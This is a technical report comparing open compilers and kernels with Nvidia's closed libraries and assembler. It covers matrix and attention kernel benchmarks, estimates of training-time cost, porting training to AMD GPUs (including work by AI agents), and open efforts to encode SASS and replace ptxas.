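| B200 | 4,096 × 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,519 | 1,067 | 70% |
| B200 | 8,192 × 8,192 × 8,192 | 1,672 | 1,033 | 62% |
| B200 | 4,096 × 4,096 × 11,008 | 1,558 | 975 | 63% |

The 11,008-column shape comes from LLaMA-7B, a Meta language model, and resembles the example layer. On the B200, multiplying two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices, which takes as much arithmetic as the example layer's multiplication, took 0.66 milliseconds with cuBLAS and 1.06 milliseconds with Triton. On a third GPU, the RTX PRO 6000, Triton was as fast as cuBLAS at all but the smallest of four square sizes, so the gap depends heavily on the chip.

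The B200 tests used Triton 3.4, but a newer version did not close the gap. In *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) from Georgia Tech and Meta tested Triton 3.8 on a GB300, a later Blackwell system. They ran multiplications in fp16, another 16-bit format, using 390 shapes from 16 open-weight models. For multiplications above 5 billion operations, the Triton kernels from `torch.compile` reached 61 to 88 percent of cuBLAS's speed, depending on the layer type.

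Yang and colleagues also fused the operation that follows each multiplication into the same kernel. For 96 shapes, `torch.compile` then reached 85 to 125 percent of the speed of cuBLAS followed by a separate kernel. But launching kernels took 82 percent of the time in that cuBLAS baseline, so saving a launch made a large difference. Saving one would matter much less for the example layer, whose multiplication takes far longer than a launch.

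One reason for the gap on Blackwell is that ordinary Triton kernels use the chip less efficiently. *TileBench* (2026) compared Triton on a B200 with cuTile, Nvidia's own tile language. Triton used a smaller tile for matrix multiplication, so it loaded 21.5 gigabytes instead of 10.7. Its tensor cores were active in 52 to 69 percent of cycles, against 79 to 81 percent for cuTile.

Kernels also run faster on Blackwell when they give groups of warps different jobs, such as loading data, starting multiplications and writing results. In ordinary Triton, the programmer describes the work of a whole block and the compiler decides how to divide it among warps. Guan and colleagues argue that compilers can take a long time to catch up with such hardware features, even when experts already know what a fast kernel should do.

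### How specialised open kernels close the gap

Kernels that experts write for a particular chip come much closer to cuBLAS. JAX's *Writing high-performance matrix multiplication kernels for Blackwell* starts with a 50-line kernel that reaches half of cuBLAS's utilisation and, according to JAX, matches or exceeds cuBLAS after several rounds of improvement. Nvidia's *Matmul (Blackwell)*, a similar tutorial for its kernel language Tilus, starts at about 491 trillion operations per second on B200. Its seventh version reaches about 1,610 trillion and equals cuBLAS on an 8,192-cubed fp16 multiplication.

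These results suggest that cuBLAS's advantage comes mostly from engineering that others can repeat without secret access to the hardware. The work is substantial, though, because each chip and each kind of shape needs its own tuning. Large square matrices are also the easiest case in which to show good results. Guan and colleagues tested TLX on more awkward shapes on a GB200, including one where each output number is the sum of 65,536 products. They report that kernels of about 200 lines performed in the same range as PyTorch's standard library.

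*TLX.ops* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 1 December 2026) introduced a catalogue of TLX kernels for matrix multiplication, attention, normalisation and other operations. The engineers, from Meta and AMD, report speedups of up to 1.4 times over the vendors' matrix libraries. That is the best result across both vendors' GPUs, so it is weak evidence of the average gain over cuBLAS. The engineers also maintain lists of shapes from real workloads and test the kernels against them for correctness and speed. This maintenance is a large part of what a vendor library normally provides.

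The same post shows how specific the tuning can be. On Blackwell, a kernel can start multiplying the next tile while other warps write out the previous one. In a 1,024 × 12,800 × 1,152 multiplication, signalling the end of a tile without making the tensor cores wait cut the kernel's running time by 2.2 percent. TorchTLX has a setting that uses TLX templates wherever they are eligible instead of timing them against cuBLAS.

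The libraries also add support for new number formats. In its post on cuBLAS 12.9, Nvidia reports 6,787 trillion operations per second on a GB200 in a 4-bit format, 4.6 times the speed of the older H200 in an 8-bit one. Open kernels can catch up quickly. In Apache TVM's tests on a B200, a TIRx kernel came within 2 percent of the best alternative for Nvidia's 4-bit format and within 1 percent for an 8-bit one.

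Speeds from different tests are hard to compare, because even the values in the matrices affect speed. JAX's test, for instance, used random normal values, which according to JAX are among the slower inputs. The ratio between two kernels' speeds in the same test is a better guide.

### Attention kernels

Many developers already use FlashAttention, a family of open kernels by academic and industry researchers, in place of cuDNN's attention. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) compares a TLX kernel with FlashAttention-4, the version for Blackwell. Stashuk, Yu and Shah work at Meta and Colfax Research, and Shah also helped develop FlashAttention-4. They ran the tests on a B200 in bf16, with 128 numbers per token in each attention head (one of the parallel parts of an attention layer) and sequences of up to 32,768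 tokens.

| Type of attention | TLX speed compared with FlashAttention-4 |
|---|---|
| Unmasked, forward | 13.0% faster |
| Unmasked, backward | 10.4% faster |
| Causal, forward | 1.5% slower |
| Causal, backward | 8.0% faster |

Most language models train with causal attention, in which each token can use only earlier tokens, so the causal results are the most relevant here, especially the one for the backward pass, which takes more computation than the forward pass. The TLX kernel's gain comes from both better scheduling and approximating exponentials in 16-bit numbers, so its outputs may not exactly match FlashAttention-4's.

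Ordinary Triton is slower. In tests by Yadav and colleagues on a B200, a Triton kernel for the forward pass of causal attention reached 526 trillion operations per second at 4,096 tokens, while a cuTile kernel reached 1,007 trillion. On the H100, which cuTile did not support, Triton ran at 94 percent of the speed of the older FlashAttention-2.

The two sets of results show that open source code can supply fast attention for both the forward and backward passes, and that the choice of kernel matters more than whether a vendor library is present. Neither set directly measures how much speed is lost without cuDNN.

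### From kernel speed to training time

A slow kernel lengthens a training step only in proportion to its share of the step. Suppose kernels from a library take up a share f of the step, and their replacements run at a fraction s of the library's speed. The rest of the step, 1 − f, takes as long as before, while the replaced part now takes f/s:

$$\frac{T_{\text{new}}}{T_{\text{old}}} = 1 - f + \frac{f}{s}$$

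With f = 0.8 and s = 0.9, the result is 0.2 + 0.889 = 1.089, so the step takes about 9 percent longer. A 90-day training run would take 98 days. The table applies the formula to some of the measured ratios for matrix multiplication:

| Replacement | s | Longer step if f = 0.5 | Longer step if f = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written TIRx on a B200, 8,192 cubed | 0.96 | 2% | 3% |
| Triton on an H100, LLaMA-7B shape | 0.91 | 5% | 8% |
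| Triton on a B200, 8,192 cubed | 0.62 | 31% | 49% |

The values of f are assumptions, and each row treats one shape as typical of the whole step, but the difference between the rows is still large. A 49 percent increase in training time would extend the 90-day run to 134 days, or its owner would need about 50 percent more GPUs to finish on time. A 3 percent increase would add less than three days.

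If several kinds of kernel change, each gets its own f and s. Suppose matrix multiplications take 60 percent of the step and run at 0.96 of library speed, while attention takes 20 percent and runs at 0.52, which is Triton's speed relative to cuTile on the B200. The step then takes 0.2 + 0.625 + 0.385 = 1.21 times as long, and attention causes most of the delay even though it takes a smaller share of the step.

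The formula can overestimate the slowdown. If GPUs exchange data while they compute, a slower multiplication may overlap with communication that would otherwise have delayed the step. Fusion can also shorten the rest of the step, which the formula treats as constant.

Compiling a network adds a one-time delay, and Wen and colleagues found that the compiled network may have to run thousands of times before the time it saves makes up for that delay. Large training runs repeat the same step so often that the delay matters little.

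### Control over the arithmetic

Some developers have a reason to avoid cuBLAS even when it is fast, because its result for one token can change with the number of other tokens in the batch. cuBLAS chooses a kernel according to the matrix dimensions, using rules that Nvidia does not publish, and different kernels can add the same numbers in a different order. The computer rounds after each addition, so a different order can change the last digits of the result.

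DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own matrix library in the training software for DeepSeek-V4, according to Yang and colleagues. It wanted results to be identical from run to run and regardless of batch size. DeepSeek reported that its multiplications were at least as fast as a standard method in most major cases. The library's use in training is stronger evidence than a benchmark would be that a leading developer can train without cuBLAS, though DeepSeek has unusual expertise in writing kernels.

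Open libraries can also be faster than vendor libraries. In Apache TVM's B200 comparison, DeepGEMM, DeepSeek's open-source matrix library, had the fastest bf16 kernel for multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, ahead of Nvidia's cuBLAS.

Closed libraries can contain errors that users cannot repair. Yang and colleagues found that cuBLASLt leaves out the last few products of a long sum when multiplying matrices of certain shapes. With 8,648 products per output number, it dropped eight on some Blackwell GPUs. PyTorch's ordinary multiplication function never uses the faulty method, and the error affected only 60 of 110,813 random fp16 shapes on the GB300. The team found the error while writing Triton kernels that reproduce cuBLAS's results bit for bit on three GPU generations. A developer could use such kernels to replace cuBLAS without changing a model's arithmetic, but on larger multiplications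 even the optimised version reached 69 to 91 percent of cuBLAS's speed.

### Open kernels still need an assembler

Although they are open source, CUTLASS templates and DeepGEMM kernels go through Nvidia's CUDA compiler. Like Triton and TLX kernels, they normally need ptxas or another form of Nvidia's translator before they can run.

cuBLAS contains machine code that Nvidia has already assembled. Anyone who lost access to Nvidia's assembler could therefore keep running an old copy of cuBLAS on the GPUs it supports, but could not compile a new Triton kernel for those GPUs without another assembler.

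The assembler can also affect numerical results. Yang and colleagues note that it may reorder a sum if its rules classify the change as safe. When the driver does the translation, a driver update can change the last digits of a result. Full control over the arithmetic would also require control over this translation step.

### Why NCCL is different

GPUs that train on different tokens have to add up their gradients before they update the weights. A common method arranges p GPUs in a ring and divides the gradient into p pieces. In each of p − 1 rounds, every GPU passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers. Another p − 1 rounds distribute the finished sums. For a gradient of S bytes, each GPU sends

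$$\frac{2(p-1)}{p}\,S$$

bytes. With eight GPUs, each one sends about 235 megabytes per step for the example layer's 134-megabyte gradient. NCCL provides this method and others. It also takes account of how the GPUs are connected, since links inside a server are usually much faster than the network between servers.

NCCL's source code is public, so developers can inspect its methods, fix errors and maintain their own version, even if Nvidia stops developing it. They still need a CUDA compiler to build its kernels and libcuda to run them.

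Training across many GPUs requires a communication library such as NCCL. A compiler can replace a cuBLAS call with a generated kernel on the same GPU, but a communication library also has to find the other GPUs, connect to them and keep thousands of GPUs synchronized. PyTorch also includes Gloo, which can sum GPU arrays, but its developers designed it mainly for CPUs, and it is much slower than NCCL at this task.

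Compilers have begun to take over small parts of the vendor libraries' work. Guan and colleagues built a TLX kernel in which some thread blocks exchange data between GPUs while others multiply matrices. They tested it on two and four GPUs, a much simpler setting than a large cluster. There, a replacement for the vendor libraries would also have to handle the network between servers.

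## The same compilers on AMD, Intel, Google and other chips

Triton, XLA and TVM also compile for chips that Nvidia does not make. On AMD's GPUs, all three can produce finished machine code with open-source tools alone, so their design does not require a closed assembler.

### AMD: open code down to the machine instructions

AMD publishes manuals for its GPU instruction sets, and LLVM's AMDGPU backend is a complete code generator for them. On an AMD GPU, Triton's kernel for the example layer goes through Triton IR, Triton GPU IR and LLVM IR, much as it does on an Nvidia GPU. LLVM then does the work that ptxas does for Nvidia and writes AMD assembly. An assembler and a linker inside Triton's own compiled library turn this assembly into a binary, so Triton need not run a vendor's program.

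The binary is an HSACO file, AMD's counterpart to the cubin. According to LLVM's *User Guide for AMDGPU Backend*, the backend emits an ELF file that is not yet ready to load, and LLVM's linker, lld, turns it into the form AMD's runtime loader requires, a shared object much like an ordinary Linux library.

The other compilers follow the same route. MLIR runs ptxas for Nvidia GPUs, but for AMD GPUs it has an Apache-licensed pass, LLVM's *LowerGPUToHSACO.cpp*, that converts a GPU module into HSACO. XLA's executables contain HSACO on AMD GPUs and PTX on Nvidia GPUs, according to OpenXLA. On AMD GPUs, XLA replays recorded launches through HIP Graphs, AMD's version of CUDA Graphs. TVM's `rocm` target also uses the AMDGPU backend.

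Developers can also influence register allocation through documented settings. LLVM's guide lists one for the number of vector registers and another for the number of *wavefronts* that share an execution unit. A wavefront is AMD's counterpart to a warp, but it has 64 threads instead of 32 on AMD's data-centre GPUs. Developers can even change the register allocator itself, which nobody outside Nvidia can do with ptxas.

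Because of the larger wavefront, a kernel tuned for Nvidia often runs best with different settings on AMD's data-centre GPUs, even though its source code is portable. With Triton set to four warps, the example kernel's `acc` does not fit into an Nvidia GPU's registers. The same setting gives twice as many threads on AMD's data-centre GPUs, so each thread needs only 128 registers for `acc`.

An HSACO file contains instructions for particular AMD chips, and AMD has no equivalent of PTX, so developers who distribute compiled programs generally have to recompile them for a new generation of chips.

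| Component | On Nvidia GPUs | On AMD GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Final code generator | ptxas, closed | LLVM's AMDGPU backend, open |
| Mathematical functions such as erf | libdevice, distributed as bitcode | OCML, open |
| Matrix library | cuBLAS, closed | hipBLASLt, open |
| Communication library | NCCL, open | RCCL, open |
| Library that loads and launches kernels | libcuda, closed | HIP and ROCr runtimes, open |
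| Kernel module | Open | amdgpu, open and part of Linux |
| Firmware | Closed and signed | Supplied by AMD as binary files |

Everything in the right-hand column except Linux and LLVM is part of ROCm, AMD's software platform, or comes with it. AMD's engineers also do much of the work on the AMDGPU backend, so users of a new chip still depend on AMD to add support. But if AMD stopped, others could continue from the existing source code and manuals, with firmware as the main exception.

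### Intel, Google, Amazon and Huawei

Intel, like Nvidia, puts a virtual instruction format, SPIR-V, between the compiler and the chip, so its GPUs help to separate two possible causes of the dependence. *Intel GPU Software Stack* compares SPIR-V with Nvidia's PTX. The Intel Graphics Compiler (IGC) translates SPIR-V into machine code when a program runs, or earlier if the developer targets a particular GPU. Intel develops its Triton backend as a public extension, which uses the same tools as its SYCL compiler for C++ and relies on IGC for the final compilation step.

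Intel's arrangement resembles Nvidia's, except that Intel publishes IGC's source code under an open licence. A virtual instruction set therefore does not by itself make users depend on closed software. Nvidia could publish the source code of ptxas or the encoding of SASS and still keep PTX and its benefits for old programs.

| Chip | Typical route | What produces the machine code | Is it open? |
|---|---|---|---|
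| Nvidia GPU | Triton, XLA or TVM to PTX or CUDA C++ | ptxas or another form of Nvidia's translator | No |
| AMD GPU | Triton, XLA or TVM to LLVM IR | LLVM's AMDGPU backend | Yes |
| Intel GPU | Triton to SPIR-V | IGC | Yes |
| Google TPU | JAX to XLA, with Pallas for handwritten kernels | The TPU compiler in libtpu | No |
| Amazon Trainium | XLA graphs, or kernels in Amazon's NKI language | Amazon's Neuron compiler | Traditionally closed |
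| Huawei Ascend | Triton through Huawei's own backend | Huawei's BiSheng compiler | At most partly |

The Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is Google's own AI chip. Google also started XLA, but the public XLA code contains only part of the TPU compiler. It includes the HLO format and many passes that all chips share. The TPU's code generator is in libtpu, a closed binary library that JAX users install separately.

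Closed-source code therefore takes over earlier in compilation on a TPU than on an Nvidia GPU. libtpu starts from the HLO graph and determines most of the fusion and tiling that XLA's public code determines for Nvidia GPUs. Programmers can choose the tiles by hand in Pallas, but libtpu still generates the instructions.

Amazon's Neuron compiler can take PyTorch and JAX programs as XLA graphs and turn them into machine code for Trainium chips. Amazon has traditionally distributed this compiler without its source code, though it has announced plans to publish the source of more of its Neuron software, including the compiler for the Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI).

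Huawei maintains a version of Triton for its Ascend chips and promised in 2025 to open-source CANN, the software platform beneath it. Opening the libraries and the upper compiler stages would help kernel authors, but unless the published code also includes the last stage of the BiSheng compiler, they would still depend on a closed vendor tool, as Triton's users do on Nvidia GPUs.

### What Meta had to rewrite to train on AMD GPUs

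An open code generator makes it possible to port a program to another chip but doesn't ensure that it runs fast there. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta and AMD, gives the most detailed account of the work needed to make it fast. It compares AMD's MI350X with Nvidia's B200 for training recommendation models, which predict what a user will click on. Meta already used AMD GPUs for inference and now trains on tens of thousands of MI350Xs.

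| Part of the software | Main change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| hipBLASLt, the matrix library | New kernels and a formula-based method for choosing tiles | 93% of the efficiency of exhaustive tuning, on average |
| RCCL, the communication library | New protocol and routing | From half of NCCL's speed to within 10–15% of it |
| Handwritten Triton kernels | New settings and some new code | 6–52% less time than on the B200 |
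| CUDA kernels | Translation into HIP, AMD's version of CUDA C++, and fewer updates to shared memory locations | Up to 4.3 times faster in one case |
| TorchInductor | AMD-specific tile sizes and register limits | Still 30% slower than the B200 on transformer kernels |

The matrix library needed work because recommendation models use thousands of different matrix shapes, too many to time in advance. The new method, Origami, predicts the running time for each tile size instead. One part of its model counts how many rounds a GPU with N compute units needs to process all the output tiles:

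$$\text{rounds} = \left\lceil \frac{\lceil m/M_T\rceil \, \lceil n/N_T\rceil}{N} \right\rceil$$

Here M_T and N_T are the tile's height and width. The MI350X has 256 compute units, so the example layer's 4,096 tiles would take exactly 16 rounds. With 8,200 tokens instead of 8,192, the layer would need 4,224 tiles and 17 rounds, so the multiplication would take about 6 percent longer for 0.1 percent more data. Meta and AMD reduce such losses by choosing other tile sizes or by splitting the remaining work along the k dimension.

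Another difficulty is that the MI350X has eight compute chiplets, each with 32 compute units and its own cache. If neighbouring tiles go to different chiplets, each chiplet has to load the data those tiles share. By Origami's cache formula, 32 compute units working on a four-by-eight block of 256 × 128 tiles would find 83 percent of their data in the cache. A strip of one by 32 tiles would lower this to 65 percent and double the traffic to slower memory.

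RCCL had the same kind of problem. One of its protocols wrote data in 128-byte pieces, but AMD's cache lines hold 64 bytes, so every piece was split in two. A new protocol with 64-byte pieces doubled the speed of two common exchanges. Since RCCL and hipBLASLt are open source, engineers at Meta could work on them directly and contribute the changes, which they could not have done with cuBLAS.

With Triton, the engineers did not have to rewrite Meta's kernels in another language, but they did have to change which tiles run near each other, how many wavefronts share an execution unit, the size of the matrix instructions, and how far ahead the kernel loads data. AMD's MI350X has no equivalent of the unit that moves data in the background on Nvidia's H100 and B200, so loading far ahead takes up memory without much benefit.

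They also changed GELU. Triton's fast version uses the hyperbolic tangent, which AMD GPUs compute from a sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), with some extra arithmetic. Because

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tanh u\right) = \sigma(2u)$$

a kernel can use the sigmoid directly and skip the detour. With this and other changes, the forward pass of one attention kernel went from 1.47 to 0.59 milliseconds and became faster than on the B200.

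The MI350X trained ten production models at an average of 101.2 percent of the B200's speed, with the same number of GPUs and the same batch sizes. Its relative speed ranged from 82 to 130 percent, and it was slower on six of the ten models. Training loss on the two chips differed by no more than 0.3 percent.

The comparison applies to Meta's air-cooled servers, which limit the B200 to 750 watts. The standard B200 uses 1,000 watts, as Meta's MI350Xs do, and would presumably be faster. Meta also lets the MI350X exceed its power limit for fractions of a second, which speeds up training by 3 to 6 percent.

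Matrix multiplication was still AMD's weak point, taking 1.3 to 1.7 times as long on the MI350X as on the B200. That matters more for language models. If multiplications take 60 percent of a training step on the B200 and everything else runs equally fast, the step would take 18 to 42 percent longer on the MI350X. The loss would probably be smaller in practice, because part of the gap comes from TF32, a number format that the MI350X has to imitate with three 16-bit multiplications, and language models mostly train in 16-bit or smaller formats. Zhang and colleagues have trained language models on more than 2,000 MI350Xs, but have left the detailed results for a later paper.

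### AI agents and the cost of a port

At Meta, AI agents now do part of the work of porting CUDA code to AMD. They translate the code, read the compiler's error messages and correct the code until it builds. They can also write a substitute for a small CUDA library that has no AMD version.

Meta also gives its agents written rules for speeding up kernels. One attention kernel's backward pass took twice as long on the MI350X as on the B200 because many threads were adding to the same memory locations, which is slow on AMD's chiplets. An agent rewrote the kernel to add up the values in registers and store the result once. This cut the time from 32 to 14 milliseconds, which made the kernel 15 to 20 percent faster than on the B200 and the whole training run 25 percent faster. Across dozens of Triton kernels, the agents succeeded more than 80 percent of the time.

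Zhang and colleagues expect these rules to carry over to TPUs and Trainium, because the agents need only a language for writing kernels in tiles and a compiler for it. Neither has to be open, so a closed compiler does not prevent AI-assisted ports, but it limits how far an agent can trace a problem.

Anthropic says its model Claude Mythos Preview cut the work of bringing up AMD's MI355X for inference from as much as 12 months to about three days and wrote almost all of the kernels by itself (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*). The MI355X is a liquid-cooled relative of Meta's MI350X and has a higher power limit. Anthropic disclosed the result to investors before its stock-market listing, according to 快科技's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026).

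The three days of work covered prompt processing, the stage when a language model reads its input before answering, for one internal model. The goal was a usable speed, a lower standard than matching a well-tuned Nvidia system. Training would also need backward kernels, an optimiser and communication between many GPUs. The 12 months are an estimate of how long the work would otherwise have taken, but the saving is half a year in 快科技's headline.

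An earlier account describes the same work or a very similar project. 李's *一周末打通AMD全套适配* reports that Anthropic's Tom Brown, speaking at an AMD event in July 2026, said one engineer had set Claude to work on a single rack of MI355 chips and left it running over a weekend. By Monday, the engineer had a chart showing that the model's speed on the new hardware had risen throughout the weekend. Brown said the team had expected the work to be a big project.

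AMD's openness may have helped. SemiAnalysis' *Can AMD Break the CUDA Moat* argues that AMD is well placed for work by AI agents because its compiler and most of its kernels are open source. An agent that gets slow code from LLVM can read LLVM's source to find out why, and change the compiler if necessary. With ptxas, it can only try different PTX or settings and measure the result. But agents also write fast kernels for Nvidia GPUs, so openness is not required.

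A port of this kind replaces one vendor's software with another's. Anthropic plans to deploy up to two gigawatts of AMD's next generation of GPUs, and AMD lists its ROCm software as part of the system. Anthropic would not need ptxas, cuBLAS or libcuda on those machines and could read or modify most of their replacements, but it would still run AMD's firmware.

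## Attempts to replace the assembler

People who can get AMD's chips can avoid ptxas, Nvidia's assembler, by switching to them. Anyone who wants to avoid it on Nvidia's GPUs needs a substitute. Researchers and volunteers have built parts of one, recently using AI for much of the work. Reports of their results are easy to misread because compiling "without Nvidia's compiler" can mean any of three tasks that differ greatly in difficulty.

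| Task | Starts from | Produces | Work left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing PTX | Triton or CUDA source | PTX | Everything ptxas does |
| Encoding instructions | SASS text with registers, order and waits already chosen | 128-bit instruction words | Choosing the instructions, registers, order and waits |
| Replacing ptxas | PTX or another intermediate form | A kernel that the GPU can execute | Loading and launching it |

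### Writing PTX with a language model

In *AI as a Compiler*, researchers from Stanford and the Swiss university EPFL gave GPT-6 Astra the source of a Triton kernel and had it write the PTX directly, without Triton's intermediate forms. Their software assembled each attempt, compared its output with that of Triton's version and timed it. The model used the results to find what was slowing the kernel down and write new versions, until it had spent its budget. Simple kernels generally cost less than $1.50 in model fees, and matrix multiplications and convolutions about $5 to $12.

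The researchers tested twelve common kernels on GPUs from three generations (the L40S, H100 and B200), and ten kernels from recent papers on the B200 alone. Triton's versions used the fastest settings that autotuning found for each GPU. The model's kernels ran at 0.83 to 3.34 times the speed of Triton's.

The best result came from BitDelta, a method that uses one-bit weights. Triton's code unpacks each bit with integer arithmetic and stores the result in shared memory before multiplying, while the model's PTX turns the bits straight into inputs for the tensor cores. Simple activation functions such as ReLU finished within about 1 percent of Triton's speed. For ordinary matrix multiplication, the outcome depended on the chip and the number format:

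| Speed relative to Triton | L40S | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit matrix multiplication | About 1.00 | 0.83 | About 1.00 |
| 8-bit matrix multiplication | 1.15 | 1.61 | About 1.00 |

The kernel most like the example layer multiplies two matrices and applies SiLU, an activation function similar to GELU. On the H100, the model's version ran at 0.96 times Triton's speed at 16-bit precision and 1.72 times at 8-bit precision.

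A kernel that matches Triton on 16-bit multiplication could still be far slower than Nvidia's cuBLAS library. In B200 tests by Yadav and colleagues, an earlier version of Triton reached only 62 to 70 percent of cuBLAS's speed on that task. The models are improving quickly, though. With the same budget, GPT-5.4 reached 0.73 times Triton's speed on 16-bit multiplication, GPT-5.5 reached 0.87, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.97, and GPT-6 Astra matched Triton.

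### Checking code that a model wrote

A language model writes new code each time, so each kernel needs its own check, whereas a conventional compiler applies the same rules to every kernel and its developers can find and fix a faulty rule. The Stanford and EPFL team ran every candidate on random inputs designed to provoke overflow and rounding problems. They also tested whether the model relied on familiar patterns. In one case they named a kernel ReLU and wrote comments asking for GELU, and the model correctly followed the code.

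Tests on sample inputs can miss errors, so the team also used Volta, a program that tries to prove that two PTX kernels compute the same thing. (It shares its name with an Nvidia GPU generation.) When they accepted only kernels that Volta could verify, matrix multiplication, FlashAttention and convolution became slower than Triton's versions, while the two simpler kernels lost nothing. These are the results for 16-bit kernels on the B200, relative to Triton:

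| Kernel | Fastest that Volta verified | Fastest that passed the numerical tests |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Matrix times vector | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Matrix multiplication | 0.24 | 1.03 |
| FlashAttention | 0.78 | 1.37 |
| Convolution | 0.77 | 1.35 |

Volta did not cover the newer instructions that make matrix multiplication fast on Hopper and Blackwell. The researchers added support for many of them, which increased the code that users have to trust from 42,000 lines to 60,000. The extended version could check ten of the twelve common kernels and six of the ten recent ones. But the researchers do not claim that their additions are sound, so the tool might approve a faulty kernel. It also does not account for rounding.

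The experiment replaced Triton's compiler, which was already open source, but still relied on Nvidia's closed assembler to turn every candidate into SASS. Even a perfect proof would cover only the PTX, so a bug in the assembler could make a verified kernel return wrong results.

Conventional compilers from outside Nvidia tend to stop at PTX. Booth, a hobbyist's open-source compiler for CUDA, HIP and Triton code, encodes instructions for AMD's RDNA graphics chips itself, without using LLVM, but generates PTX for Nvidia's GPUs.

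### Encoding SASS

An *encoder* turns one line of SASS text into the 128 bits the chip reads. An *assembler*, in the usual sense, encodes a whole kernel, works out the addresses its jumps refer to, and packs the result into a file such as a cubin. Unlike ptxas, neither has to decide which instructions the kernel should contain.

Nvidia publishes a disassembler that turns machine code into SASS text, but no tool that does the reverse. Researchers who need exact control over the instructions therefore use unofficial assemblers. *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation* (2026), for example, uses the open-source CuAssembler, which dates from 2019, for its measurements.

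Gai (2026), in *Learning Exact NVIDIA SASS Encoders with F2 Linear Algebra*, presents F2Asm, an open-source program that learns the encoding from examples of Nvidia's machine code and the matching SASS text. It covers Hopper, data-centre Blackwell and Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Its method uses arithmetic on single bits, in which 1 + 1 = 0, an operation known as XOR and written ⊕. Suppose that the program has seen one instruction three times, with register R0, R1 and R2 in the same position. If w(R) is the instruction word for register R, then

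$$w(R3) = w(R0) \oplus w(R1) \oplus w(R2)$$

because 3 is 11 in binary and so combines the bits of 1 and 2. F2Asm can therefore encode an instruction it has never seen. R4 would need a bit that is absent from all three examples, so the program refuses to encode it instead of guessing.

Gai tested F2Asm by disassembling cubins, encoding the text again and comparing the result with the original machine code:

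| Cubins | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training, three GPU generations | 3,225 | All machine code identical |
| Held out from training, Rubin | 3,608 | All machine code identical |
| Nvidia's cuTile Python, Rubin | 5 | Could encode 81.5% of instructions |
| GROMACS, a molecular simulation program, Rubin | 23 | Could encode 85.4% of instructions |

The held-out files contain 12.8 million instructions, so a perfect result is good evidence that F2Asm is accurate on the instructions it supports. But Gai chose these files so that the training data covered every instruction in them. The two unseen libraries are a better test of how F2Asm handles new code. A single missing instruction is enough to stop a kernel, and F2Asm rejected at least one instruction in 24 of the 28 files from those libraries. It reproduced the other four files exactly.

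Gai then let F2Asm learn from the 24 files. It needed only 1,504 additional independent examples to cover all 17,159 distinct instructions that it had refused before. That total counts the same operation with different registers or numbers as separate instructions. The gaps are easy to fill if compiled code containing the missing instructions is available. Such code normally comes from Nvidia's tools, and for Rubin much of it came from a preview release of CUDA. F2Asm could not have learned the encoding of a new chip for which Nvidia had released no compiled code.

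Supporting related chips seems to take little extra work, since one encoder served five Blackwell targets and another served three Rubin targets. Outsiders also now know a large part of the SASS encoding. *EoSS*, a framework for exploring SASS, includes validated instruction sets for seven architectures from Volta to Blackwell, each with 443 to 1,239 executable instruction classes.

### What an encoder leaves undone

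F2Asm's input already contains the control bits that set the waits between instructions. In Gai's tests, ptxas or another Nvidia compiler had chosen those waits, along with the instructions, their order and their registers. Compiling a new kernel would require other software to make these choices. F2Asm also carries over parts of Blackwell cubins whose purpose Nvidia has not documented.

basalt, an open-source tool for Nvidia's GeForce RTX 50 cards, tackles the waits. Its developer measured what happens on an RTX 5070 Ti when an instruction needs a result that takes four cycles to arrive. With waits of one, two or three cycles, the card returned a wrong answer and reported no error. A special setting makes the chip wait for all outstanding results, but an instruction then takes about nine times as long. An assembler with no timings at all could use that setting to produce correct code, though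 it would be far too slow for training.

To test basalt's scheduler, the developer kept the instructions and register assignments that ptxas had chosen but replaced its control bits with ones that basalt computed. All 439 kernels that allowed a comparison produced byte-identical output. By basalt's estimate, its waits add about 5 percent to the time spent issuing instructions.

An earlier version of the scheduler passed tests on all seven of the developer's hand-written kernels, but in a run over 300 kernels, 41 had errors. The developer had only one card to test on, and basalt does not support data-centre chips such as the B200, which use a different encoding.

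Access to SASS is also useful to people who don't want to replace ptxas. Gai describes CuAsmRL, a 2025 system that reorders the SASS of Triton kernels on Ampere GPUs, keeps the original control bits, and measures whether the new order is faster. It made the kernels 9 percent faster on average and up to 26 percent faster, so a substitute for ptxas could produce equally fast code without copying its output exactly.

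### NAK, Mesa's open compiler

NAK is a complete compiler for Nvidia's machine code, written by volunteers and company engineers. It is part of Mesa, an open-source graphics project, and NVK, Mesa's Vulkan driver for Nvidia GPUs, uses it. NAK does the same job as ptxas, from selecting instructions to encoding them, but starts from Mesa's intermediate representation instead of PTX.

This gives TVM a possible route to SASS without any Nvidia compiler, because its `vulkan` target produces code that Vulkan drivers accept. Triton and XLA have no such target among the routes described so far, so they would need a translator from PTX, or from an earlier stage, into NAK's input.

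The hardest part of NAK's early development was tracking dependencies between instructions. Ekstrand, in *nouveau,nvk*, proposed a first draft after about six months of work. It ran most of Vulkan's official compute tests on Turing GPUs. Register allocation worked well, but dependency tracking did not, and users had to make the GPU run instructions one at a time to avoid random failures.

NVK needed the finished compiler to pass the full test suite, according to Collabora's *NVK reaches Vulkan conformance*. Mesa's *NVK* page now lists the driver as conformant with Vulkan 1.4 on Maxwell (2014) and all later generations.

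*Nouveau/NVK Update* (Ekstrand, 2025) reports that by autumn 2025, NVK's matrix multiplication was "within 90%" of the speed of Nvidia's own driver. It used a Vulkan extension that gives programs access to the tensor cores. Several developers had worked on it, the first starting almost a year earlier. Correcting the shared-memory settings alone doubled the speed. A new scheduler cut the estimated cycle count of compiled programs by 14 percent.

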